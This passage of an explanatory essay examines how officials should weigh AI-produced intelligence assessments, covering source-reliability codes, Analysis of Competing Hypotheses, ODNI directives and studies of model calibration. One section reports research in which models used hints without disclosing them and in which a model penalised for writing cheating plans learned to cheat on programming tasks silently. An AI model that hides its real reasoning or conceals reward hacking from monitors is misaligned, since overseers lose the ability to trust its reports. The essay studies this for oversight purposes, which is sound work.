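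The 2025 experiment also showed that the formula used to measure inconsistency largely accounted for an earlier finding that people contradict themselves most when the letter and number conflict, as in A5. With a different formula, people repeated their own ratings most closely when the letter and number conflicted moderately, as in A3. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) reports that agreement between different analysts fell sharply as the two grades moved apart.

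People also disagree about what the codes mean as probabilities. Karvetski and Mandel asked 227 Canadian graduates how likely a claim was to be accurate, and the average answers were 83 percent for A1, 59 percent for C3 and 44 percent for F3. In earlier unpublished research, 82 intelligence experts gave 93, 61 and 53 percent. F means only that nobody can judge the source, but a reader who takes 44 percent literally will treat an untested source's word as slight evidence for the opposite if there are just two possibilities.

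The same experiment shows how graded evidence should combine. Police want to know whether someone who painted graffiti is a gang member or a street artist. Suppose a background check makes "artist" 75 percent likely. An F3 informant, who is right 55 percent of the time, also says "artist". An A1 informant, who is right 95 percent of the time, says "gang member". If the three are independent, the odds that the suspect is an artist are

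(75/25) × (55/45) × (5/95) ≈ 0.19

or about 16 percent, which leaves 84 percent for "gang member". In the cases with this structure, the participants' own readings of the codes implied that the hypothesis backed by the A1 informant was 71 percent likely on average. When they judged the whole case, they gave it only about 58 percent, after scaling so that their two answers summed to 100. They had read the A1 as strong evidence and then made too little use of it. An agency could avoid some of these problems by replacing each code with a probability and letting software do the multiplication, though the result would be only as good as the probabilities.

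### What would earn an AI system an A?

An older NATO standard reserves an A grade for a source that is "tried and trusted". Nobody has tried the treaty system on the intentions of foreign cabinets, so it gets an F on that subject. It might deserve a high grade for translating cables or finding every mention of a minister in 10,000 pages, since people can check that work. So a single grade for the whole system would be misleading. A new version should also get an F until somebody tests it, even if it has the same name.

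A human agent earns trust partly through access, because he witnessed events or knows someone who did. An AI system has no such access and is closer to an analyst, with documents as its sources. If it accurately summarises a forged cable, the system has worked reliably but the information is still false. The official therefore needs a grade for each important document as well as one for the system.

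Confirmation must come from an independent source. The number should therefore hardly improve when a second AI model reads the same file and agrees, but it might improve if the country's own inspectors report the same thing.

To earn an A for judging intentions, a system would need a long record on such questions, limited to those whose answers eventually became known. Even then, "completely reliable" would be an overstatement, because a long run of correct answers cannot rule out occasional errors. The official would learn more from a description of the task tested, the number of cases checked and the number of errors found, and the letter would add nothing to that. Handlers also test human agents with questions whose answers they already know. The ministry can test an AI system this way too, which American analysts could not do with Curveball.

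### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Good sources do not help an analyst who reasons badly from them. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, worried that analysts settle on one explanation early and then collect support for it. His remedy was *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (ACH), a technique for testing several explanations side by side. Structured techniques of this sort became compulsory in American intelligence under a 2004 law that followed the September 11 attacks and the invasion of Iraq, according to Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*. They describe ACH in eight steps:

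1. Identify all the possible hypotheses.
2. List the significant evidence.
3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence, and rate how consistent each item is with each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
4. Remove evidence that does not help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up only the negative ratings in each column. The hypothesis with the total closest to zero is the most likely.
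6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical items meant something else.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Name indicators to watch for in future.

Mandel and colleagues give an example in which one hypothesis has the ratings {2, 2, 2, 2, −2} and another has {0, 0, 1, 0, −1}. The table applies these ratings to the treaty.

| Evidence | The government will withdraw | The government is bluffing |
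|---|---|---|
| Lawyers draft a notice of withdrawal | 2 | 0 |
| The government stops paying treaty fees | 2 | 0 |
| The prime minister attacks the treaty in speeches | 2 | 1 |
| Generals plan exercises that the treaty forbids | 2 | 0 |
| The finance minister praises the treaty | −2 | −1 |
| Total of negative ratings | −2 | −1 |

ACH ranks bluffing first because it gives no weight to the four items that strongly fit a withdrawal. But if each of those items is twice as likely when the government means to withdraw as when it is bluffing, and the finance minister's remark is half as likely, the evidence shifts even odds to 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × ½, or 8 to 1, in favour of withdrawal.

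The rule may come from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that observations can refute a scientific law but never prove it. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. But "the government will withdraw" is a claim about a single case, and a minister's friendly remark cannot refute it.

The scoring also depends on what each analyst means by "highly". Suppose three analysts agree that five items count mildly against hypothesis A and that three items count somewhat more strongly against B. They all rate each item against A at −1, for a total of −5. The first analyst rates each item against B at −2, for a total of −6, and prefers A. The second rates two of those items at −2 and one at −1, so the hypotheses tie. The third saves −2 for extreme cases, rates each item at −1 for a total of −3, and prefers B.

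Most of the technique's problems come from step 5. Other parts are sound. Evidence that is equally likely under every hypothesis should not affect the conclusion, and ODNI already requires listing alternatives.

### Testing the technique on analysts

Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts. Half had just been trained in it and had to use it, while the other half could work as they liked. All read about a captured man from an invented region and estimated how likely he was to belong to each of four tribes. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as being employed or speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. If the characteristics are treated as independent, the correct probabilities were 8, 15, 46 and 31 percent.

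The analysts who used ACH were off by an average of 26 percentage points per tribe, and the others by 21. The difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that ACH made analysts less accurate, but there was no sign that it made them more accurate either. The ACH group was much better at identifying which characteristics were informative, but did not use this to produce better probability estimates.

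Both groups made a more basic mistake. The man had to belong to exactly one tribe, so each analyst's four probabilities should have summed to 100 percent. The sums averaged 177 percent in the ACH group and 154 percent in the other. Mandel and colleagues replaced each analyst's answers with the nearest set that summed to 100. For example, 20, 30, 40 and 30 percent became 15, 25, 35 and 25. This reduced the average error across all 50 analysts from 23 points to 15. Averaging all 50 analysts' corrected answers reduced it to 9, a total cut of 61 percent. Averaging the answers of just three analysts gave most of the gain from averaging.

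The 61 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds, because anyone who ignored the evidence and answered 25 percent for every tribe would have been off by only 13.5 points, a smaller error than the average analyst's even after the correction. Averages of random answers, corrected in the same way, approach 25 percent for each tribe, and Mandel and colleagues found that averaging reduced the error in random answers about as much as it did for the analysts. Averaging improved the ranking of the tribes only for the analysts, so their answers contained some shared knowledge that individual errors had obscured. The experiment also used only one problem, with one set of correct answers.

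Karvetski and Mandel's graffiti experiment tested ACH again, with vaguer evidence and informants graded for reliability. ACH users' judgments were no more coherent than those of people without a technique, and their answers were slightly less consistent across pairs of cases that differed only in having their labels swapped. Evidence that a user considered no better than a coin toss still affected the scores about a third as much as evidence the user considered certain.

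Heuer had already rejected this kind of evidence in a 2010 email that Mandel and Tetlock quote. He asked whether people could simply trust their common sense that checking evidence for inconsistency improves analysis. He said he would be inclined to ignore any experiment that did not copy exactly how agencies use ACH, and "stick with my common sense judgment". Mandel and Tetlock find this ironic because Heuer had warned analysts against clinging to their beliefs.

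Some of the defenders' objections are stronger. They point out that analysts rarely get exact percentages and a complete list of hypotheses, and that ACH may help most when the hard part is thinking of the alternatives. Neither experiment tested that, because both supplied the hypotheses. Mandel and colleagues reply that a method that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to succeed on a messy one. That is reasonable for the scoring step but less so for the earlier steps. Defenders also say that ACH is meant to rank hypotheses, not to produce probabilities, but the ACH group in the British experiment did not rank the tribes significantly better.

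A later look at the British analysts' written work showed that the experiment had compared two groups that worked in fairly similar ways. Four fifths of those without ACH training had drawn a matrix like ACH's on their own, and most of the ACH group had departed from the rule of counting only inconsistent evidence. The problem ACH was designed to solve may also be less common than Heuer thought. In another experiment, with 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets, only 19 percent relied solely on evidence that supported a hypothesis, while 66 percent weighed evidence on both sides.

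Heuer also argued that the matrix shows colleagues where they disagree, a benefit that does not depend on the score. If the treaty system produced a matrix, the official could see that the system's conclusion depends on, say, the unpaid fees, and could ask the embassy whether the government is simply short of money. For that purpose, the official should keep the matrix, ignore the totals, and ask how much more likely each piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other.

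### Rules for AI in American intelligence

In January 2025 the US intelligence agencies received a general directive on AI, ICD 505. This directive, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), makes staff responsible for any analysis or decision they derive from AI. The rule is awkward to apply to the CIA's report with no human involvement, because someone has to answer for its conclusions even if no person wrote them.

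Staff must also be able to review, challenge, and reject or replace AI findings "when appropriate". This lets analysts disagree with a finding but doesn't help them tell when they should. The directive also requires agencies to audit their AI systems, keep a register of models, and test for unexpected changes in performance. Agencies can do these things well for translation. For judgments of intent, an audit can confirm which model and documents produced the answer, but usually not whether the answer was right.

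Under the directive, agencies should tell recipients when an agency's AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for example with a watermark. Agencies may omit the label for operational or security reasons or to protect sources and methods, so a missing label does not prove that no AI was involved. Most of the directive also does not cover free public AI tools that staff use lawfully, without modification, and on the same terms as everyone else.

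Separate rules govern citations. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* requires references, descriptions of sources and summary statements. A narrower standard, ICS 206-01, took effect in December 2024 and covers public and commercial information. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reports that this standard explains how to cite AI-generated reports and services, including generative AI. According to Pangea Research, the citation must be detailed enough for a reader to judge what the tool contributed and how far to trust it. The model's name alone would not be enough, because the same model can answer differently with another prompt or other settings.

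The rules may change. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (2026) reported in March that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence was drafting a new policy framework and standards to speed up the use of AI, including in cybersecurity.

Citing an AI system also differs from citing a cable, because the cable may be evidence about the cabinet, while the AI's output is an inference from evidence the reader might have found elsewhere. If an analyst cites both the cable and an AI summary of it, a hurried reader may count them as two sources. As with Curveball's many reports, the reader needs to trace each claim to its original source.

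### Is the stated reasoning the real reasoning?

The treaty system can give reasons for its conclusion, and the official can treat them as an argument. If the system cites a cable, the official can read it. This works even if the system reached its conclusion in some other way, just as a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the mathematician thought of it.

But much of a judgment about intentions cannot be checked like that. The system may write that the prime minister's tone suggests a settled decision, and the official has no independent way to assess tone. It would help to know whether the tone influenced the answer, or whether the system relied on something less relevant and produced the explanation afterwards. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reflects what determined the output.

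A model's explanation often does not reflect how it reached its answer. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, and justified it with arguments that did not mention the pattern. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent.

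METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, repeated the exercise that year with hints too complicated to use without working through them. The written reasoning then nearly always showed that the model had used the hint. A model that needs many written steps to reach an answer has to write down the important ones, but it can use a simple hint without mentioning it. The models tested are now old, but the distinction probably still matters. A long calculation of how many missiles a factory could build is likely to be a fair record of how the system got its number. A system may need no written steps to form an impression of a leader's intentions, so its explanation of that impression deserves less weight.

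Training can further weaken the connection between a model's explanation and how it reached its judgment. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat on programming tasks, the model learned to cheat without mentioning those plans. Similarly, if a developer rewards explanations for looking careful, the model may learn to write them that way even when its judgments are careless.

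Removing documents can show whether the system's confidence depends on the evidence, and it can also test a stated reason. Suppose the system puts the chance of withdrawal at 80 percent and gives one embassy cable as the main reason. The official removes that cable and runs the system again in a fresh session. If the estimate drops to 45 percent, the cable mattered about as much as stated. If it drops only to 79 percent, either the other documents support the same conclusion or the explanation was wrong, and removing those documents one at a time may show which. The official can also change something that should be irrelevant, such as the order of the documents, and see whether the estimate changes. But an explanation can be accurate even when the inference it describes is bad. For example, an estimate that depends heavily on a forged cable would pass the first test.

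### When one AI checks another's reasoning

An overseer with too many reports to read may ask a second AI system to review them, and this reviewer also sees the first system's explanation. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a long account of diligent checking would persuade the reviewer to approve bad work, and found the opposite.

Chen and colleagues gave five AI reviewers 19 tasks in which an assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several criteria, such as a low price and good service. The recommendation was either correct or broke one criterion, and the customer reviews shown always included the one that exposed the error. They varied the assistant's account of its work and whether each customer review came with the name of the restaurant it described. Some versions had no account. In the most elaborate account, the assistant claimed to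 have specifically verified the criterion that the bad recommendation broke.

The reviewers caught at least 99 percent of the errors, whatever the account contained. But they also rejected a lot of correct work, and rejected more when the account was detailed. When the customer reviews did not name the restaurant they described, the reviewers rejected 39 percent of correct recommendations without an account and 60 percent with a detailed one. The increase was mostly in three open-weight models, the worst of which went from 58 to 96 percent. The rates for two versions of Claude Opus rose much less, from 22 to 30 percent and from 26 to 37 percent.

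For 1,000 recommendations, half of them wrong, adding the detailed account would prevent about 7 missed errors and cause about 105 extra false alarms. Adding it is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. The reviewers' accuracy would fall because they had become more suspicious, though they could still distinguish good work from bad about as well as before. An accuracy score alone would not reveal the reason for the drop.

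Chen and colleagues removed much of the problem by labelling each customer review with the restaurant's name. In about 60 percent of the wrongful rejections, the AI reviewer had complained that it could not tell which restaurant a customer review was about. With the labels, this complaint disappeared, and the three susceptible models' false alarms on the most elaborate account fell by 21 to 32 points. Those models still rejected more correct work as the account grew longer, often because no customer review confirmed that a criterion was met. The worst model was also as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it rightly accepted one, so a user could not have used its confidence to filter out its mistakes.

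These results come from restaurant recommendations, with the evidence of each error always in view, so they do not show that an elaborate explanation is harmless when the error is hidden. They still suggest how the ministry should set up a second AI system to review the treaty report. The ministry should label every document with its origin and subject, and have the reviewer form its own view from the documents before it sees the first system's reasoning. It should also include some reports known to be sound, to see how many the reviewer rejects. But if the only sign of a forgery lies outside the file, the reviewer is no more likely to find it than the first system was.

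## Stating how likely and how well-founded a judgment is

An analyst might base an estimate of a 60 percent chance that a government will leave a treaty on dozens of cables that agree, or on one rumour and a guess. Readers cannot tell which from the number alone, so American intelligence agencies ask analysts to state both how likely a judgment is to be true and their *analytic confidence*, meaning how well-founded they think the judgment is.

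For likelihood, ODNI's ICD 203 gives analysts a choice of two sets of terms.

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

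Confidence has no such scale. Analysts may base it on the logic and evidence behind a judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on how well they understand the topic. They must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. They may write "The government will probably withdraw. We have low confidence in this judgment because it depends on one cable", but not "We have low confidence that the government will probably withdraw".

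### An undefined requirement

The rule did not end the confusion it was meant to prevent. ICD 203 had required confidence levels since 2007 without defining them. In 2019 researchers at the National Intelligence University, which educates American intelligence staff, reviewed how agencies used these levels. Their paper, later released by ODNI (2024), found that most agencies used "high", "moderate" and "low" but disagreed about the criteria for each. All of them put the quality of sources first. Some also considered how many assumptions the analyst had made, how hard the question was, or whether an adversary might be deceiving them. Senior readers kept asking what the levels meant, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default.

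The researchers set out four options:

- *Reinforce:* keep confidence levels, define them clearly and make every agency use them in the same way.
- *Refine:* rebuild the concept, which agencies had borrowed from statistics without the formulas that support it there.
- *Replace:* find another way to express uncertainty.
- *Do nothing.*

They asked readers to choose an option and did not recommend one, but they suspected the concept was at fault. If so, better guidance would not help much.

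Analysts sometimes give a confidence level but no likelihood. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) cites the 2017 American assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. The CIA and FBI had high confidence that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency (NSA) had moderate confidence. The key judgments used none of the likelihood terms, so a reader could not tell whether the NSA thought the claim was less probable or only less well supported.

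### Is confidence already part of the probability?

The university researchers thought that some combinations of probability and confidence make no sense. In their view, an analyst might say with moderate confidence that "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow", but not with low confidence that it "almost certainly" will. Presumably they thought that nobody with poor evidence should be almost certain. If that is right, the weakness of the evidence has already lowered the probability, and adding a separate confidence level counts that weakness twice.

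Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* recounts how CIA director Michael Hayden briefed President George W. Bush in 2007 about a reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. Hayden had no doubt that the reactor was part of a weapons programme. But analysts had found no plant for reprocessing the fuel and no work on a bomb, so he could offer the judgment only with low confidence. Bush replied that his policy of pre-emption required an imminent threat, and decided not to strike.

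Hayden's position was coherent, because thin evidence leaves a probability close to where it started, which may be near 0 or 100 percent. For example, a doctor can be almost certain, before doing any tests, that a patient does not have a very rare disease. The same probability can have a strong or weak basis, so confidence is not simply part of the probability.

It is less clear that the difference should affect a decision. Suppose two AI systems each give a 60 percent chance of withdrawal. System A has read hundreds of relevant documents, and another week's reading would not change its estimate. System B has read one cable and expects a week's inquiry to move its estimate to 30 or 90 percent, with equal probability. The official is considering sanctions that gain one unit if the government intends to withdraw and lose one unit if it does not.

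If the official must decide today and won't face the choice again, both estimates lead to the same answer. Sanctions gain 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 units on average, so the official should impose them. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that this holds for any range of probabilities. Someone who thinks 30 and 90 percent equally plausible but acts as if the chance were 45 percent is giving the lower figure more weight than they think it deserves.

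If the official can wait a week, the estimates lead to different decisions. Waiting has no benefit with system A. With system B, the official will impose sanctions if the estimate rises to 90 percent, for an average gain of 0.8 units, and do nothing if it falls to 30 percent. Waiting is therefore worth 0.4 units on average, twice as much as acting now, before subtracting any loss from the delay.

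The two systems also differ over repeated decisions. If an agency acts on 100 of system A's 60 percent judgments, about 60 should prove right. If system B's doubt concerns something that affects all its judgments, such as how to interpret hostile speeches, then either about 30 or about 90 will prove right. The average is the same, but with system B the agency risks many more mistakes, and it can learn a lot from the first few outcomes.

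Some people would treat the two estimates differently even for a single, immediate decision. Courts exclude hearsay even though it may make guilt more likely, and many people think a government should not harm anyone without concrete evidence. Their concern is whether an action can be justified to the people it harms. An official who shares this concern may refuse to impose sanctions based on system B's estimate while still thinking withdrawal just as likely.

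### How far could the estimate move?

In spring 2011, Barack Obama's advisers gave him several probabilities that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, including 40, 60, 80 and 95 percent. Obama complained that the discussion gave him "not more certainty but more confusion" and settled on about 50 percent. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that the four figures average 69 percent. The lowest estimate also came from a team told to be sceptical, which was a reason to give it less weight.

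Averaging is reasonable here because the advisers had seen the same evidence, but it can give a very inaccurate estimate when advisers have seen different evidence. In another of Friedman and Zeckhauser's examples, two analysts start from a 5 percent chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30 percent, and the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40 percent. If the two discoveries are independent, together they imply a chance of about 84 percent, far higher than either analyst's estimate.

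Obama also had to decide whether to wait. Friedman and Zeckhauser propose that analysts should express confidence as *responsiveness*, meaning how far new information could move the estimate within a given time. For example, analysts might have told him that the chance was 70 percent, and that within a month there was:

- a 35 percent chance of confirming that bin Laden was there
- a 15 percent chance of ruling it out
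- a 50 percent chance of learning nothing decisive, which would leave the estimate at 70 percent

These figures have to average to the current estimate, and they do: 0.35 × 100 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.50 × 70 = 70. An analyst who expects new information to raise the estimate on average should raise it now. An overseer can therefore check the current estimate against the forecast of future estimates without knowing the truth.

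Responsiveness describes what happened better than "low confidence" does. When officials first told Obama about the compound in autumn 2010, he asked them to gather more information. By the following spring they had run out of practical ways to gather more, and the people inside might leave at any time. The evidence was still circumstantial, but there was much less reason to wait.

In their later article, Friedman and Zeckhauser distinguish responsiveness from two other things that people mean by confidence: how reliable the evidence is, and how widely reasonable analysts disagree. They tested all three on 223 national security professionals at the National War College in Washington. In one scenario, about a raid to free hostages from a compound, participants read that the chance of finding the hostages there was 60 or 75 percent, along with a short statement about each kind of confidence.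 All three kinds influenced their views. Responsiveness affected whether they wanted more information at least twice as much as it affected any of their other answers, and this is where it should matter most. The experiment shows that officials can use these distinctions when someone spells them out, but it does not show that their decisions improve.

An AI system could easily report its responsiveness, and the ministry could partly test the report by adding an invented reply from the embassy to the treaty file, running the system again and checking whether the estimate moves as far as the system predicted. The test would not show how likely the embassy is to send such a reply. Responsiveness may also be very low for a bad reason, because the system ignores new evidence.

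### What "likely" means to readers

In 1951 an American intelligence estimate described a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped to write it, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but a State Department official told him he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. He described the case in his 1964 essay "Words of Estimative Probability". Kent proposed giving each phrase a fixed range of probabilities. "Probable" would mean 75 percent, give or take about 12, and "almost certain" 93 percent, give or take about 6.

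Ten years after the Yugoslavia estimate, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30 percent chance of success. They told President Kennedy in a written report that the plan had "a fair chance". According to Friedman and colleagues, the report's author meant "not too good", but Kennedy took the phrase to mean that the odds were favourable.

Readers also disagree about what common probability words mean. *"Very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) collects older research on how people interpret them. In a 1967 study, the average reading of "likely" was 72 percent. In a 1982 study, the middle half of the answers for "likely" ran from 55 to 85 percent. That is close to ODNI's range of 55 to 80 percent, but about half of the readers gave answers outside 55 to 85. Printing the official scale in a report helps only readers who look at it.

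AI models may also misread these phrases when they summarise analysts' reports. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites earlier research in which language models translated such phrases into numbers much as people do, except that a model's existing beliefs about a claim distorted the translation. A model that already assigns a high probability to a withdrawal may therefore interpret a cautious analyst's "likely" as a higher number than the analyst intended.

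Many analysts still prefer words to numbers. *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, 2018) suggests that people find words easier and more natural, and like being able to convey that their judgment is uncertain. Others object that a number such as 63 percent implies more precision than anyone has about world politics.

### What rounding costs

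Friedman and colleagues tested that objection on 888,328 numerical forecasts about matters such as elections and nuclear tests. 1,832 people made these forecasts between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament run for American intelligence. The team rounded each forecast to the midpoint of a wider band and recalculated its Brier score, for which lower is better. If the finer distinctions were only noise, rounding should not have made the forecasts less accurate. The table shows the average increase in the Brier score after rounding. "Superforecasters" were the top 2 percent of performers each year.

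| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| ODNI's seven bands | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three equal bands | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two equal bands | 31.4% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' losses look very large partly because their original errors were very small. Someone who gives a 1 percent chance to an event that does not happen scores 0.0001. Rounding the forecast to 7 percent, the midpoint of the lowest of seven equal bands, raises the score to 0.005, which is about 50 times worse but still very good. ODNI's scale avoids most of this loss because its bands near 0 and 100 percent are narrow.

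Most forecasters lose very little accuracy by using ODNI's seven bands. The true loss from using words is probably larger, because the calculation assumes that every reader knows the midpoint of each band. The forecasts were also about events only 76 days away on average, so they do not show how much precision is worthwhile in forecasts about 2050.

A small average loss can still matter for a particular decision. "Very unlikely" covers 5 to 20 percent, so a doctor who should treat for meningitis when its probability is above 10 percent cannot tell from the phrase whether to treat. The scale also starts at 1 percent, so it cannot distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from one in a million.

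In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used the official scale, and proposes a less precise one with four bands that people might actually use. Friedman and colleagues did not test four bands, but the loss of accuracy would presumably lie between the losses for seven and three. Analysts' neglect of the official scale is hardly a reason to give an AI system fewer bands, since it can report a number every time without extra effort.

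### Does admitting uncertainty lower trust?

An agency may worry that admitting doubt will make readers stop believing it. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In the first, 1,122 people read about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in Britain. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

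Average trust in the number was 4.52 on a seven-point scale without any mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The drop for the range was not statistically significant. Readers trusted the people who wrote the report about as much with the range as without it, and slightly less with the sentence. When van der Bles and colleagues combined their first four experiments, the range did reduce trust in the number, by about a quarter as much as the sentence did. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of the BBC News website saw different versions of a real article on unemployment, and adding a range made no detectable difference to trust.

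Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues found much the same in a study of 10,519 people's reactions to COVID-19 statistics, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023). Giving a range may have slightly reduced trust in the number but not in its source. Individual readers can react quite differently from one another, though. In older research on environmental risks, reviewed in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, 25 to 49 percent of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 percent took them as a sign of the opposite.

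These results support using numbers rather than vague words, although the comparison is not entirely fair because the range showed readers how wrong the estimate might be, while "somewhat higher or lower" did not. Lower trust is also appropriate if a figure is less certain than readers had assumed. Adding only the word "estimated" did not make readers think the number was more uncertain.

The experiments concerned measured quantities, so their results may not apply to a judgment about what a cabinet intends. They also did not test statements about the quality of the underlying evidence, which analytic confidence describes. Van der Bles and colleagues leave testing those to future research.

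### What models know and what users think they know

Users usually have to guess from a language model's fluent prose how likely its answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared such guesses with the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. In the first experiment, 122 people read questions with a model's answers and explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was correct.

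The researchers then measured how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50 percent. The models' internal confidence scored 75 to 78 percent, but the readers' estimates scored only 59 to 60 percent. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also generally overestimated the models' accuracy. The models' internal confidence therefore contained useful information about their reliability that their explanations did not convey.

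In a second experiment, longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AI reviewers of restaurant recommendations instead became more suspicious. People may therefore need protection from trusting long explanations too much, and AI reviewers from trusting them too little.

Steyvers and colleagues also had the models begin explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". When they counted only the cases where this wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates were closer to the truth and better separated right answers from wrong ones. But readers who had to answer the questions themselves did not get more of them right. They could better tell when to doubt the model, but did not know enough to replace its answer. The models are now old, but the result about explanation length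 concerns human readers, who have changed less.

Developers can also train a model to choose hedging words that fit its confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) matches each phrase to the probability that people usually take it to mean. The method estimates the model's confidence by comparing an answer with the model's other answers to the same question. A model that makes the same mistake every time will therefore learn to state it firmly.

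### Do stated probabilities match accuracy?

An official can avoid the problem of wording by asking the system for a number, but the number may be wrong. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and had them state the probability that each answer was right. Some questions, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day, were nearly impossible to answer without having been there. Someone who guesses among four options and always says 25 percent would get a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103. Five models did worse than the guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

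A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, but one person is a weak basis for comparing models with people. Newer models have replaced most of those tested. Still, the results show that a model can answer many questions correctly while giving probabilities that are worse than useless.

Newer models can be badly overconfident on harder tasks. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50 percent chance of settling. They removed 13 that turned out to be already solved or badly stated. The model gave itself an average 61.7 percent chance of success on the other 87, but settled only nine of them (10.3 percent). Its Brier score was 0.351, much worse than the 0.25 it would have received for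 saying "50 percent" every time.

The request may have encouraged inflated estimates, because the model had to produce 100 problems whether or not it could find that many promising ones. But the estimates were still informative. The model settled 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75 percent chance, and 5 of the other 70. Like assessor C in the earlier table, it could partly tell good prospects from bad ones but greatly overstated its chances. Nine successes are too few to measure precisely how well it could tell them apart. A mathematician could reasonably use the ranking to choose what to try first, but should not expect 60 percent of the attempts to succeed.

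The stated number may also fail to reflect information inside the model about whether its answer is right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activity contains a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer is right, but that a nearly unrelated pattern of activity determines the confidence they state. The researchers read the accuracy signal and adjusted the model's activity so that its stated confidence matched, which reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven. To do this, the ministry would need access to the model's internal activity, and it would need answers it could check to confirm that the signal still worked for questions about foreign cabinets.

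### What a usable assessment looks like

The official needs a claim precise enough for someone to score later, a numerical probability, a plain account of the evidence, and a statement of how far the estimate could move before the deadline. The system's developer should add its record on similar questions. For the treaty, all this could fit in a few lines:

> The government will probably give formal notice of withdrawal by 30 June (60 percent). The evidence is thin, mainly one unconfirmed embassy cable and two hostile speeches, which a bluffing government might also have made. The file contains no reports from inside the cabinet. Without the cable, the estimate would be 45 percent. By Thursday, the embassy could find out whether the government has cancelled next year's inspections. There is a 40 percent chance that it has, which would raise the estimate to 90 percent. Otherwise it would fall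 to 40 percent. On past questions about trade and troop movements, 118 of the 200 claims that this version rated at about 60 percent came true. Nobody has tested it on cabinets' intentions.

If preparing for a withdrawal is worthwhile when its probability is above 5 percent, the official can begin at once, since every estimate in the statement is far above that. Expelling the country's ambassador might be worthwhile only above 70 percent, so that decision should wait for the embassy's answer. The official can also check that the possible new estimates average out to the present one (0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 40 = 60). All of these numbers could still be wrong, but on 30 June the ministry can check whether the government gave notice and start building a track record of the system's estimates about cabinets. It could not build that record if the system had called withdrawal a "serious possibility".

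## How people use advice they cannot check

A well-written assessment helps only if its reader gives it the right weight. Researchers usually aim for *appropriate reliance*, which they define as following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An experimenter with an answer key can score people against this definition, but the official can't use it as a rule for the treaty report without already knowing whether the government will withdraw.

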